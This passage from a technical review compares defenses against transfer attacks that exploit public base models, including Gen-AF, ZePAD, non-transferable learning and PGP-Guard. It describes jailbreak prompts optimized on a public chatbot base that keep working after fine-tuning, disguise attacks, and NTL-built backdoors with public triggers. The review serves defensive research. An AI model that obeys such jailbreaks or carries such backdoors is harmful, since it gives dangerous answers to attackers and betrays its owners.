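summed over all pairs. If w and w′ are both 0.5, the pair adds nothing. If the attack changes the relation so that w′ is 0.1, the pair adds about 0.51. Training thus discourages perturbations from rearranging the images in feature space, for example by moving a dog away from the other dogs and toward the ships.

The second stage is meant to recover accuracy on ordinary images. Gen-AF changes the weights of one layer at a time, within a set limit, in the direction that most raises the loss on adversarial examples, and records the increase. A small increase means the layer matters little for robustness. Gen-AF then freezes the 80 percent of layers that matter most and fine-tunes the rest on ordinary images.

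In one test on STL-10, a set of small photographs, the first stage gave 77.8 percent clean accuracy and 75.9 percent accuracy under attack. The second stage raised these to 82.1 and 77.5 percent.

Unlike ordinary adversarial training, Gen-AF's published algorithm generates all its adversarial examples before training begins, when the encoder is still identical to the public base. If the experiments also worked this way, Gen-AF is more like PubDef than its description suggests. The encoder would learn to resist a fixed set of attacks made on the base, but it would not be trained against attacks that exploit new weaknesses created by the training.

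### Accuracy and cost

Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF on encoders from ten pretraining methods, six tasks and five attacks. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the ten encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The attack is AdvEncoder, which did the most damage to these models on average. It could change each pixel by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ordinary training, clean | Gen-AF, clean | Gen-AF, attacked |
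|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 63.0 | 89.4 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| Traffic signs | 89.1 | 99.6 | 95.3 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 71.9 | 79.2 | 71.1 |
| STL-10 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| House numbers | 71.1 | 76.7 | 60.0 |

For comparison, Lei and colleagues ran AdvEncoder on undefended classifiers for the same six tasks, using a similar set of ImageNet encoders. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 13 to 43 percent across tasks.

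The gains in clean accuracy are surprising, since adversarial training usually lowers it. The rise of 26 points on animals probably means the ordinary models were poorly trained or the two groups differed in some other way. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell on some tasks, as expected, from 93 to 85 percent on CIFAR-10 itself and from 93 to 86 percent on house numbers. In the worst case, an STL-10 model fell from 83.2 to 60.6 percent.

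Some models also did much worse than the averages. One model built on a CIFAR-10 encoder classified 84.4 percent of ordinary images correctly but only 14.2 percent under Ban and Dong's attack. An animal classifier's accuracy fell from 86.1 to 34.4 percent under the same attack. An owner would have to test each combination of encoder and task, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

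The team compared Gen-AF with TRADES, a standard adversarial training method that penalizes a model when its outputs for an image and an altered version of it differ. On STL-10, with an ImageNet encoder, ordinary training gave 62.8 percent clean accuracy. TRADES gave 50.8 percent, which the AdvEncoder attack reduced only to 50.7. Gen-AF gave 68.7 percent, falling to 62.3 under attack. Gen-AF was more accurate in both conditions because it preserved the encoder's knowledge, not because it resisted the attack better. It lost about 9 percent of its accuracy to the attack, while TRADES lost almost none.

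Lei and colleagues describe Gen-AF less favorably, saying it cuts clean accuracy from 81.99 to 68.69 percent. But the first figure is for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, and the second is for one pretrained on ImageNet.

Gen-AF was also faster, taking 21 seconds for one pass through the STL-10 training data, compared with 61 seconds for TRADES starting from the same encoder. Reusing a fixed set of adversarial examples would explain much of the difference. Both kinds of accuracy improved as Zhou and colleagues increased the training data from 500 to 5,000 images, so owners with little data should expect worse results.

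None of the attackers in the main tests adapted to the defense. They all started from the unmodified public encoders, and some didn't have the right one. The team varied the attacker's images, the size of the perturbations in training and the encoder's design, but these variations are no substitute for testing an attacker who runs Gen-AF on a copy of the encoder. Such an attacker could use the public Gen-AF code.

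### Robustness without decoupling

Gen-AF doesn't aim for decoupling. It has no term that rewards differing from the base, and its low learning rate keeps the encoder close to the base. Any general robustness should therefore come mostly from shortening the target's gradient rather than turning it away from the base's. This is an inference, since Zhou and colleagues report accuracies and not gradients. If they trained only on fixed attacks from the base, the model may have become robust to those perturbations while its gradient stayed long in other directions. It would then be partly decoupled from the base by accident, and attacks made with a better surrogate could still succeed.

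Moving farther from the base made Gen-AF worse. With an encoder learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the first stage gave only 56.1 percent clean accuracy on STL-10 and 54.9 percent under attack. At 0.01, both were below 25 percent. Large steps destroyed the encoder features that the model needs to recognize both ordinary and altered images.

A method for CLIP, OpenAI's public model that matches images to text descriptions, makes resemblance to the base an explicit goal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights farther from the original than ordinary fine-tuning did and hurt its performance on new tasks. Their method, PMG-AFT, trains CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples with three loss terms:

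- The model should give each altered image its correct label.
- Its output for the altered image should be close to the original CLIP's output for the same altered image.
- Its output for the altered image should be close to its own output for the unaltered one.

The second term is almost the opposite of decoupling. If an altered image also fools the original CLIP, this term pulls the new model toward the same mistake, and the other two terms have to counteract it. Even so, adding it to an earlier method, TeCoA, raised average clean accuracy from 47.0 to 58.3 percent and accuracy under attack from 27.0 to 28.4 percent. Adding the third term raised accuracy under attack to 32.0 percent but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7 percent. So a model can become more robust while its outputs stay closer to the base's.

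The next table gives average accuracies in percent over 16 datasets. The models were trained on only one of them, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks used each model's own weights and could change each pixel by up to 0.004, a tenth of the limit in the Gen-AF tests. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
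| None (original CLIP) | 60.0 | 17.4 | 1.7 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8 | 13.8 | – | 234 |
| TeCoA | 47.0 | 27.0 | 10.3 | 551 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7 | 32.0 | 17.9 | 849 |

PMG-AFT was slightly more accurate on average than ordinary fine-tuning, but took 3.6 times as long. It is less attractive to an owner who cares about a single task, because on the dataset used for training it got only 46.9 percent of ordinary images right, compared with 58.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning was also far from solving the problem for CLIP. Even with very small perturbations, the best model misclassified more than four fifths of images under AutoAttack. These figures date from 2024, and newer methods may take less time or lose less accuracy.

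### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker can respond to robust fine-tuning by adversarially training the public base and using the result as a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) gives the most direct reason to worry about this. The study adversarially trained 36 image-network designs on ImageNet, then selected eight surrogates and 16 larger targets, with half of each group adversarially trained. The table shows the targets' average percent accuracy on images altered to fool the surrogates, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

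| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates worked better against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, and the difference was larger against the adversarially trained ones. The study's explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely on large, meaningful parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary networks rely more on textures that differ from model to model. Since robust models rely on the same parts, perturbations that disrupt those parts would work on many of them.

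The size of the perturbations limits what the result shows about a defense like Gen-AF. The models were trained against changes of about 0.008 per pixel, but the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.063, eight times as much. At 0.02, attacks using the models' own weights had already cut accuracy to between 6 and 25 percent. The experiment therefore compares surrogates at an attack strength where the targets had little robustness left. It doesn't show that a robust surrogate can defeat a target within the perturbation limit its owner trained for. The tests by Fenaux and colleagues, described earlier, found a much smaller advantage for defended surrogates.

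How much a better surrogate helps depends on how short the target's gradient has become. Suppose again that the loss must rise by 1 and the perturbation has size 0.5. If robust fine-tuning shortens the target's gradient from 4 to 2.5, the attack needs a cosine of at least 0.8. The untouched base might give 0.6, which is no longer enough, while an adversarially trained copy might give 0.9 and succeed. If training shortens the gradient to 1.5, even a perfect surrogate raises the loss by only 0.75. An owner can therefore estimate the worst case by attacking the model through its own weights, as in the PMG-AFT tests. An attack that uses only the untouched base, as in Gen-AF's main tests, fails in both cases, so its failure doesn't show which case applies.

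None of these studies tested an adversarially trained copy of a base against a robustly fine-tuned model from the same base, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *Defense That Attacks* found that even ordinary surrogates worked well against larger networks of the same family, and a base and its fine-tuned version are usually more alike than two such networks. In the prompt-injection study described earlier, an attack made on a defended Llama 3 often worked on a similarly defended Llama 3.1. But Zheng and colleagues had much less success with an adversarially trained base as the surrogate, even though their targets had only ordinary fine-tuning. A robust surrogate is therefore not always a strong one, even against models fine-tuned from it.

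### Adding encoders with other origins

Lei and colleagues designed ZePAD, their 2026 successor to Gen-AF, to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. ZePAD combines three encoders, each with its own classifier. Two are public encoders that were pretrained with different methods and are then fine-tuned on adversarial examples. The owner trains the third from scratch on unaltered private images. ZePAD averages the three classifiers' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. The third encoder's classifier tends to be the most confident on ordinary images, and the other two tend to be more confident on adversarial ones.

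On STL-10, with the same ImageNet encoder as in the comparison with TRADES, ZePAD had 82.1 percent clean accuracy and 73.3 percent under AdvEncoder, both more than 10 points above Gen-AF. Unlike Gen-AF, it must run three encoders on every image. Its protection also weakened quickly when the attacker changed pixels by more than the expected limit. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack fell from 79.5 percent with changes of 0.04 per pixel to 57.8 percent with changes of 0.06.

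Part of ZePAD's benefit comes from using different encoders. In one test on animals, a classifier built on a single public encoder had 35.5 percent accuracy under attack. Adding the other two encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 59.4 percent, and adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 74.7 percent. The added encoders don't descend from the one under attack, so they give ZePAD some separation from it that Gen-AF lacks.

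Lei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew both public encoders, and ZePAD still averaged 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They call this a white-box test, but the attacker had neither the fine-tuned weights nor copies fine-tuned in the same way. Three months later, they published a targeted attack that they crafted on one encoder and tested on eight others pretrained with different methods. It produced the attacker's chosen label 56 to 81 percent of the time on average, depending on the starting encoder. The encoders' weaknesses overlapped far more than ZePAD's design assumes, although adversarial fine-tuning, which these encoders lacked, might have stopped many of the attacks.

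## Non-transferable learning and what its barrier blocks

Non-transferable learning (NTL) tries to stop a skill that a model learned on one kind of data from carrying over to another kind. For example, a model trained on handwritten digits can usually read some house numbers too, and NTL tries to remove that extra ability without making the model worse at reading handwritten digits. This is a different sense of "transfer" from the one used so far, in which an attack made on one model also works on another. NTL involves only one model and was not invented to stop attacks, so despite its name it is not a form of decoupling.

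*Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) aims to protect models as commercial property. With non-transferable learning (NTL), a company could train a recommendation system for adults that works badly for teenagers. An owner could also train a model to fail on images that carry a faint secret pattern. A stolen copy would fail on those images too, while the pattern would barely affect an unrelated model, so testing a model on them could show who owned it.

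*Catch-Only-One* (2025) uses "non-transferable" in another sense, to describe data recoded so that only one chosen model can use it. On ImageNet, one authorized network classified 80.2 percent of the recoded images correctly, while unauthorized networks of other designs classified at most 12.9 percent correctly. The method protects data from unwanted models and does not protect a model from attackers.

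### Rewarding failure on forbidden data

NTL trains on labelled images from a permitted domain and a forbidden one, and minimizes this loss:

P − min(1, 0.1 × Q × D), where D = min(1, 0.1 × M)

P is the model's error on permitted images and Q is its error on forbidden ones. M, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how distinct the features of the two domains are by comparing feature similarity within each domain with similarity across them. M is 0 if the two sets of features coincide and approaches 2 if they form two tight clusters far apart.

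Because of the minus sign, error on forbidden images lowers the loss, so training pushes the model to fail on them. If M is 2, then D is 0.2, and a forbidden error of 20 lowers the loss by 0.4. An error of 50 lowers it by 1, which is the cap. Any further error has no effect on the loss, so it can't outweigh the permitted task.

If M is 0, the reward is 0 no matter how large the error is. Wang, Xu and colleagues included M because they feared that rewarding error alone would change only the final classifier. Someone could then restore the forbidden skill by retraining that classifier on a few labelled images. If the owner has no forbidden images, a second network generates substitutes by varying the permitted ones.

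On five collections of digit images, the method reduced accuracy on permitted data by 1 to 2.3 percent and accuracy on forbidden data by about 80 percent, to little better than guessing. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell from 97.0 to 11.7 percent on forbidden data and only from 91.3 to 89.2 percent on permitted data. When generated images replaced the real forbidden ones, the average drop on forbidden data ranged from 61 to 83 percent.

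Non-transferable learning reduces accuracy on permitted data more when the data is harder. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) tested the original method and four successors on nine groups of datasets. Ordinary training averaged 83.0 percent accuracy on permitted data, while the five methods' averages ranged from 69.6 to 79.0 percent. On DomainNet, a large and varied image collection, the original method cut accuracy on permitted data from 45.6 to 7.6 percent. On photographs of household and office objects, it lowered accuracy on forbidden data only from 36.9 to 32.4 percent.

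### Adversarial examples on permitted data

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained all their networks from ImageNet weights, so these were fine-tuned models with a public base. The team didn't attack the networks through that base, and no term in the loss involves it. The model trains like an ordinary classifier on permitted images, which is where an owner needs protection.

In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked NTL models with small image perturbations computed from the models' own weights. The perturbations easily changed the labels of permitted images, as they do with ordinary classifiers. They hardly changed the incorrect labels that the models gave forbidden images, because NTL moves those images into a cluster far from any decision boundary.

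The barrier can also make a model less reliable on permitted images. In *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, Hong, Shen and Liu (2024) tested models trained on handwritten digits by adding random noise to the permitted images. At one noise level, an ordinary model got 95.6 percent right, the original NTL method 66.1 percent, and a successor called CUTI-domain 9.1 percent. The NTL models tended to treat slightly altered permitted images as forbidden ones and gave nearly all of them the same label with high confidence. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer might therefore not need a surrogate.

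### Turning the method against a public base

To use NTL for decoupling, an owner might craft adversarial examples on the base and treat them as the forbidden domain. The original loss would then train the fine-tuned model to misclassify those examples. Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a dog so that the base calls it a ship. The owner wants the fine-tuned model to answer "dog", but the loss is lower for any other answer, including "ship".

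The result would resemble a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular pattern. Hong, Chen and colleagues built backdoors this way. They used CIFAR-10 images marked with a pattern as the forbidden domain and added a loss term to choose the wrong label. The models gave that label to 98 to 100 percent of marked images and still classified about 90 percent of ordinary images correctly. Ban and Dong's attack also adds the same pattern to every image, and anyone with the base model can compute that pattern. An owner who used their attack to define the forbidden domain might therefore install a backdoor whose trigger is public.

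Such a model might still resist some targeted attacks, because NTL usually gives all forbidden images the same label, which may not be the one the attacker wants. Untargeted attacks would nearly always succeed.

For a chatbot, the loss could instead measure how unlikely a particular harmful answer is. Rewarding a high loss would then make the model less likely to give that answer, but the model could earn the same reward by wording the harmful answer differently. Training the model to refuse avoids this problem. It also sets a definite goal, as DVERGE does, and the survey by Hong and colleagues reports that such goals make training more stable.

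An image classifier could learn to label attacked images correctly, as PubDef does, or to reject them as suspicious. NTL's term for distinct features suits rejection, since it would make attacked images easier to detect. It would probably interfere with correct labelling, because an attacked image of a dog should have features close to those of other dog images. An owner who chose rejection could keep this term and replace NTL's reward for error with a penalty for failing to reject attacked images.

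No published work appears to use any form of NTL against attacks crafted on a public base. The survey lists three uses: proving ownership, restricting a model to permitted data, and preventing others from fine-tuning a language model for harmful purposes.

The closest precedent, *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017), predates NTL. It describes a classifier with an extra label, NULL, for inputs it should reject. During training, the researchers generated adversarial examples on the classifier itself and taught it to assign a higher NULL probability to images with larger perturbations. If they had taught it to reject every altered image equally, it would have rejected too many ordinary images, which also vary a little from the training data.

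The attackers trained their surrogates on 100 to 150 labelled images, and some could also query the target. None of their attacks transferred on handwritten digits. On traffic signs, almost none transferred when the attack changed only a few pixels, and fewer than 10 percent did when it could change every pixel slightly. Clean accuracy rose from 99.35 to 99.46 percent on digits and fell from 97.77 to 97.37 percent on traffic signs.

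These results are encouraging for rejection, but the images were small and grayscale, and the attackers had little data. A public base would give an attacker a much better starting point than 100 images. Like Wu and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues counted every rejection as a failed attack, which favors the defender.

### Attacks that restore the forbidden skill

In NTL's own setting, the attacker wants the model to work on forbidden data. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried six existing methods for removing ownership marks, and none restored accuracy on the marked images. Hong, Shen and Liu then designed an attack against NTL that was much more successful.

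The attacker has the model's weights and a tenth of the permitted training data, but no forbidden data. Slightly altered permitted images cause the same errors as forbidden ones, so the attacker can use them as substitutes. The attacker fine-tunes the model to answer the same way on an altered image as on the original, which weakens the barrier in general. With CIFAR-10 as the permitted data and STL-10 as the forbidden data, this raised accuracy on the forbidden data from 10.1 to 49.7 percent for the original method and from 9.9 to 62.3 percent for CUTI-domain. An ordinary model scored 68.5 percent. Plain fine-tuning on the same data had no effect.

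Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent attacks that change only the model's inputs. In *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to make forbidden images look like permitted ones while preserving the objects in them. The training used 1 percent of the permitted data, some unlabelled forbidden images and the model's output scores. On the same pair of datasets, accuracy on forbidden images rose from 9.8 to 61.4 percent for the original method and from 9.0 to 64.7 percent for CUTI-domain. With only half a percent of the permitted data, accuracy still reached 54.6 and 63.0 percent.

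The disguise worked less well when the domains differed more. With computer-generated pictures as the permitted data and real photographs as the forbidden data, it raised the original method's accuracy on the photographs from 6.7 to 21.7 percent. An ordinary model reached only 34.0 percent on the same photographs in tests by Hong, Shen and Liu.

The 2025 survey compared the five methods against attackers who could change the weights and had different kinds of data. CUPI-domain is a later method related to CUTI-domain. H-NTL trains the model to classify forbidden images by style instead of content, and SOPHON simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training so that the barrier can withstand it. The table shows the highest accuracy on forbidden data, in percent, that any tested attack achieved with CIFAR-10 and STL-10. An ordinary model scored 65.7 percent.

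| Method | Before attack | With permitted data | With unlabelled forbidden data | With labelled forbidden data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL | 9.9 | 44.3 | 52.8 | 37.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 42.1 | 53.3 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 43.6 | 58.4 |

None of the methods held against every attacker. CUTI-domain's 15.9 percent is weak evidence of resistance, because the attack that produced it also cut permitted accuracy from 85.1 to 13.3 percent, which ruined the model without unlocking it. SOPHON did worst in the last column, which shows the situation it was designed for.

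The best result for a defender comes from Hong, Shen and Liu, who repaired CUTI-domain by training it to treat altered permitted images like the originals. Under their attack, forbidden accuracy then stayed at 10.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. In the test with computer-generated pictures and photographs, the attack raised forbidden accuracy from 7.0 to 23.6 percent, while the unrepaired version reached 31.2 percent. The repair uses almost the same loss term as the attack, so it may not stop attacks that work differently. Neither the survey nor Xiang and colleagues tested the repaired version.

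### What this means for decoupling

These results don't show that decoupling fails. The attackers tried to make a model give right answers on forbidden data, whereas a transfer attack tries to make it give wrong answers on data it normally handles well. Most of the attacks also change the model's weights, which someone who can only send inputs to a private model can't do.

The disguise attack is more relevant because an owner who trains a model to reject inputs crafted on the base also relies on a learned boundary between two kinds of input. An attacker could use the base to produce adversarial examples, collect ordinary images easily, and then train a network to make the adversarial examples look like ordinary images. Xiang and colleagues found that their disguise still reached 59.6 percent when trained without feedback from the target, close to the full method's 61.4, so limiting queries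 might not help much. The attacker's task would be harder in one respect, because the disguise would have to preserve a delicate perturbation that still fools the target rather than just a visible object. Nobody appears to have tested this.

NTL might also hinder an attacker who builds a surrogate by copying the target. Hong, Chen and colleagues studied copying methods that need no real data because a generator invents the training images. When the target was an NTL model, the generator drifted toward the forbidden domain and the copy learned the wrong behavior. In one test, the target classified 92.7 percent of permitted images correctly and the copy 10.6 percent, about the same as guessing.

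They then used NTL's uneven robustness to filter the invented images. If a small perturbation changed an image's label, the image probably resembled permitted data, so they trained the copy on those images and trained it to give different outputs from the target on the others. The copy's accuracy rose to 69.7 percent. This version of the attack used the target's weights, but an attacker with real permitted images wouldn't need the filter. In another test, ordinary distillation on permitted images produced a copy with 80.4 percent accuracy, compared with the target's 90.8 percent. NTL therefore hinders copying, if at all, mainly when the attacker has no suitable data.

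## Secretly re-parameterizing a language model before fine-tuning: PGP-Guard

An attacker can repeat most of the defenses described so far on a copy of the base, because the methods are published and few of them use a secret (Snare's random trap tokens are an exception). PGP-Guard, a defense for chatbots, gives the owner a secret key. Before fine-tuning, the owner uses the key to rearrange and rescale the base's weights, which shouldn't change any of its answers, and then fine-tunes the result as usual. The defense appears in *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen, Yu and Sakuma, first posted in December 2025).

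### Jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues started with eight public chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, whose makers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. The team fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and math. Without an attack, both the base models and the fine-tuned models answered almost none of the harmful requests.

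The attack uses jailbreak prompts, which get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The attacker optimizes the prompts on the public base so that they still work after fine-tuning. They can fine-tune other copies of the base to guide this, but never query the target. A prompt succeeds only if another language model judges that both the base and the target gave a harmful answer. The success rate is the share of all 100 tested requests for which a prompt succeeds.

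This rate averaged 69.6 percent for models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and 89.0 percent for those from DeepSeek-7B. The attack worked 87 percent of the time on the Llama base and 100 percent of the time on the DeepSeek base, so most prompts that worked on a base also worked on the models fine-tuned from it. Two people read 50 of the harmful answers from one fine-tuned Llama model. They found specific instructions in 37, but the other 13 were vague or incomplete, so the rates somewhat overstate the practical harm.

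The team optimized an older attack on the same base models without accounting for fine-tuning. It succeeded only 24.4 and 17.2 percent of the time, so an owner who tested that attack alone would have badly underestimated the risk.

The table shows success rates in percent. The LoRA and RLHF columns cover models fine-tuned on one dataset of general instructions, and the other two columns show averages over all five datasets. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, further trains a model to give answers people prefer.

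| Base | No defense | LoRA | RLHF | PGP-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 69.6 | 72 | 62 | 18.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 62.6 | 66 | 54 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.8 | 79 | 71 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 89.0 | 85 | 70 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 71.0 | 77 | 68 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2 | 82 | 76 | 31.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 67.2 | 71 | 60 | 23.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 85.6 | 84 | 74 | 33.8 |

LoRA gave no protection, and RLHF lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 13 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, changed the success rate by at most 5 points. On Llama-2-7B, the attack worked about equally well at every learning rate and number of training passes the team tried. Between 52 and 64 percent of the attacks succeeded on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which the team fine-tuned only with LoRA.

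### How the secret key changes the weights

The transformation comes from *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025), an earlier paper that shares two authors with the PGP-Guard paper. It presents a defense against model merging, which combines the weights of several models fine-tuned from one base to get a single model with all their skills. The defense moves a finished model's weights far from the base's without changing what the model computes. Merging the protected model with another then gives a useless result.

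Each layer of a language model has two main parts, and PGP-Guard changes both. One part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately through a row of hidden units. The owner shuffles these units and reorders their connections to match:

W₁′ = P W₁,  b₁′ = P b₁,  W₂′ = W₂ Pᵀ

W₁ and b₁ determine the inputs to the hidden units, and W₂ determines how the next step uses those units. P is a permutation matrix, which only changes the order of the units, so each unit keeps the same inputs and the same effect on the output.

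The other part, attention, lets each token draw information from other tokens. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for one token and another list, called a key, for a second token. (This key has nothing to do with the owner's secret key.) The head multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score, which determines how much of the second token's value, a third list, reaches the first token. An output matrix then converts the result. PGP-Guard multiplies each query entry by a random factor and divides the matching key entry by the same factor. It treats the values and the output matrix in the same way:

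Q′ = Q A,  K′ = K A⁻¹,  V′ = V B,  O′ = B⁻¹ O

The matrices A and B hold the random factors. If a factor is 2, a query entry of 4 becomes 8 and a key entry of 4 becomes 2, but their product is still 16.

Wei and colleagues apply the transformation after fine-tuning, whereas Tan and colleagues apply it before. The order matters because transforming a finished chatbot would not change its answer to any jailbreak. Any protection must therefore come from fine-tuning proceeding differently when it starts from the transformed weights.

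### Results and costs

PGP-Guard cut average attack success from 69.6 to 18.2 percent on Llama-2-7B and from 89.0 to 31.2 percent on DeepSeek-7B. Tan and colleagues also tried six existing defenses, including extra training to refuse harmful requests. The best of these on each base model left attack success between 47 and 67 percent.

PGP-Guard had little effect on performance. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy was 28.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.3 percent with PGP-Guard. On one programming dataset, the share of answers with valid Python syntax fell from 83.1 to 80.0 percent. On another, the share of code that a parser could read fell from 100 to 96.1 percent. These two measures show only whether code is well formed, not whether it works. The transformation changes only the values of the weights, so the finished chatbot is as large and as fast as before.

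If the result holds up, PGP-Guard offers one of the best trade-offs in this field, since it lowers attack success by 44 to 58 points with almost no loss of ability. But it is hard to see why the method would work so well.

### What the attacker faces before fine-tuning

When fine-tuning begins, the protected model should answer every prompt as the public base does, so every jailbreak that works on one works on the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, an October 2025 study of attacks on inputs and on internal activations, proves more generally that if two networks compute the same function, an altered input does exactly the same harm to both, however different their activations are.

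An attack can harm a network by adding numbers directly to its activations. If a second network's activations are a random rotation of the first's, adding the same numbers to them usually has a tiny effect, which is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 4,096 activations, the number that Llama-2-7B passes between its layers, the average size of the effect is about 1.2 percent of the harm to the first network.

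Tan and colleagues explain PGP-Guard in terms of activations, arguing that the transformed model works on a different "representational basis" from the public one, which keeps attackers from directly exploiting the base's weaknesses. But a jailbreak prompt attacks the model through its text input. The attacker may study the base's activations to choose the words, but the target receives only the words.

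The transformation also changes fewer activations than this argument implies. The shuffling cancels out within the MLP and the rescaling within attention, so the activations passed between layers are the same as in the base. An attack that tampered with those activations would still transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* raises the possibility that randomly permuting a model's weights could block attacks on activations, but PGP-Guard's permutation would block only attacks that targeted the shuffled hidden units.

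Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't separate the activations much either. The same study compared 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from three fine-tuning runs. The average cosine similarity between their activations was above 0.9 for every pair, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks that fed optimized numbers directly into one version, instead of text, consistently worked on the others. For PGP-Guard to help, fine-tuning would have to change the protected model far more than it changed these.

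### Shuffling has no effect on training

The permutation can't cause such a change, because the common training methods treat all hidden units alike. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η from the weights. Let G be the gradient for W₁ in the ordinary model. In the shuffled model the gradient is P G, since each row of numbers moves along with its hidden unit. One step gives

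P W₁ − η P G = P (W₁ − η G)

which is just the shuffled version of what the ordinary model would have after the same step. The same is true of every later step. Adam, the method behind most fine-tuning of language models, also adjusts each step using a running record of that weight's past gradients, but the record moves with the weight too.

Fine-tuning a shuffled and an unshuffled base on the same data in the same order therefore produces two models that compute the same function, apart from rounding errors and any random choices during training. Rounding probably doesn't matter much, since the jailbreaks still worked after the weights were rounded much more coarsely, to 4 bits.

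Shuffling the hidden units in each MLP adds an enormous number of possible secret keys but no protection, because every order leads to the same chatbot. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units in each MLP, and the number of ways to order them has tens of thousands of digits.

### Rescaling changes the size of the steps

Rescaling affects training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying the queries and dividing the keys by the same factor leaves the model's function unchanged but makes one's gradients larger and the other's smaller.

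When one query weight and one key weight both equal 4, their product contributes 16 to an attention score. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of score, the gradient for each weight equals the other weight, which is 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary SGD subtracts 0.04 from both weights. They become 3.96, and their product falls to about 15.68.

With a factor of 2, the protected model starts with a query weight of 8 and a key weight of 2. The gradient is 2 for the query weight and 8 for the key weight, so the new weights are 7.98 and 1.92, with a product of about 15.32. Undoing the scaling gives 3.99 and 3.84, which can be compared with the ordinary result. On that scale, the query weight has moved by 0.01, a quarter of the ordinary step, and the key weight by 0.16, four times the ordinary step.

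Adam largely ignores the size of the gradient and moves every weight by about the learning rate. In the protected model, the query weight goes from 8 to 7.99 and the key weight from 2 to 1.99. Undoing the scaling turns these changes into steps of 0.005 for the query and 0.02 for the key, which are half and twice the 0.01 step in the ordinary model.

The random factors thus act like secret learning rates, one for each entry in each attention head. Two models that compute the same function at the start diverge during training, so this part of the defense could weaken the fine-tuned model's link to its base.

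It's less clear that the drift is large enough. In the Adam example, the score falls by about 0.10 in the protected model and 0.08 in the ordinary one, which is much like raising the learning rate by a quarter. Yet Tan and colleagues found that changing the learning rate made little difference to the attack. A larger factor, such as 10, would have more effect, making the key steps ten times as large under Adam and a hundred times as large under SGD. Tan and colleagues don't report the range they drew the factors from, so it's hard to judge how much rescaling disturbed the training.

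### Rotary position encoding

The rescaling may also change the function these models compute. All eight bases use rotary position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that depends on the token's position.

If a query pair and a key pair are both (1, 1) and their tokens are in the same position, the pairs contribute 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the score. If the key pair is a quarter turn ahead of the query pair, it becomes (−1, 1), and the contribution is 0. Doubling the first query entry and halving the first key entry changes the original pairs to (2, 1) and (0.5, 1). They still contribute 2 without rotation, but after a quarter turn the key pair becomes (−1, 0.5), and the contribution is −1.5 instead of 0.

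The rotation mixes the two entries of a pair, so their factors no longer cancel if they differ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that a change to the queries and keys preserves every score exactly when it commutes with the rotations. For simple rescaling, this means that both entries of a pair must have the same factor. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) also finds that rotary encoding rules out most of the transformations that would otherwise leave attention unchanged.

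PGP-Guard adopts Wei and colleagues' algorithm, which draws a separate scaling factor for every entry of a head. Their proof that the function stays the same omits position encoding. The omission didn't matter for the image models in most of their tests, because those models don't use rotary encoding. They also tested Llama 2, which does, and for each task they list a single accuracy figure for both the protected and unprotected versions (99.8 percent on one task and 99.7 on another). If they measured both versions, the rescaling did little harm on those tasks, but they may have assumed the accuracies were equal.

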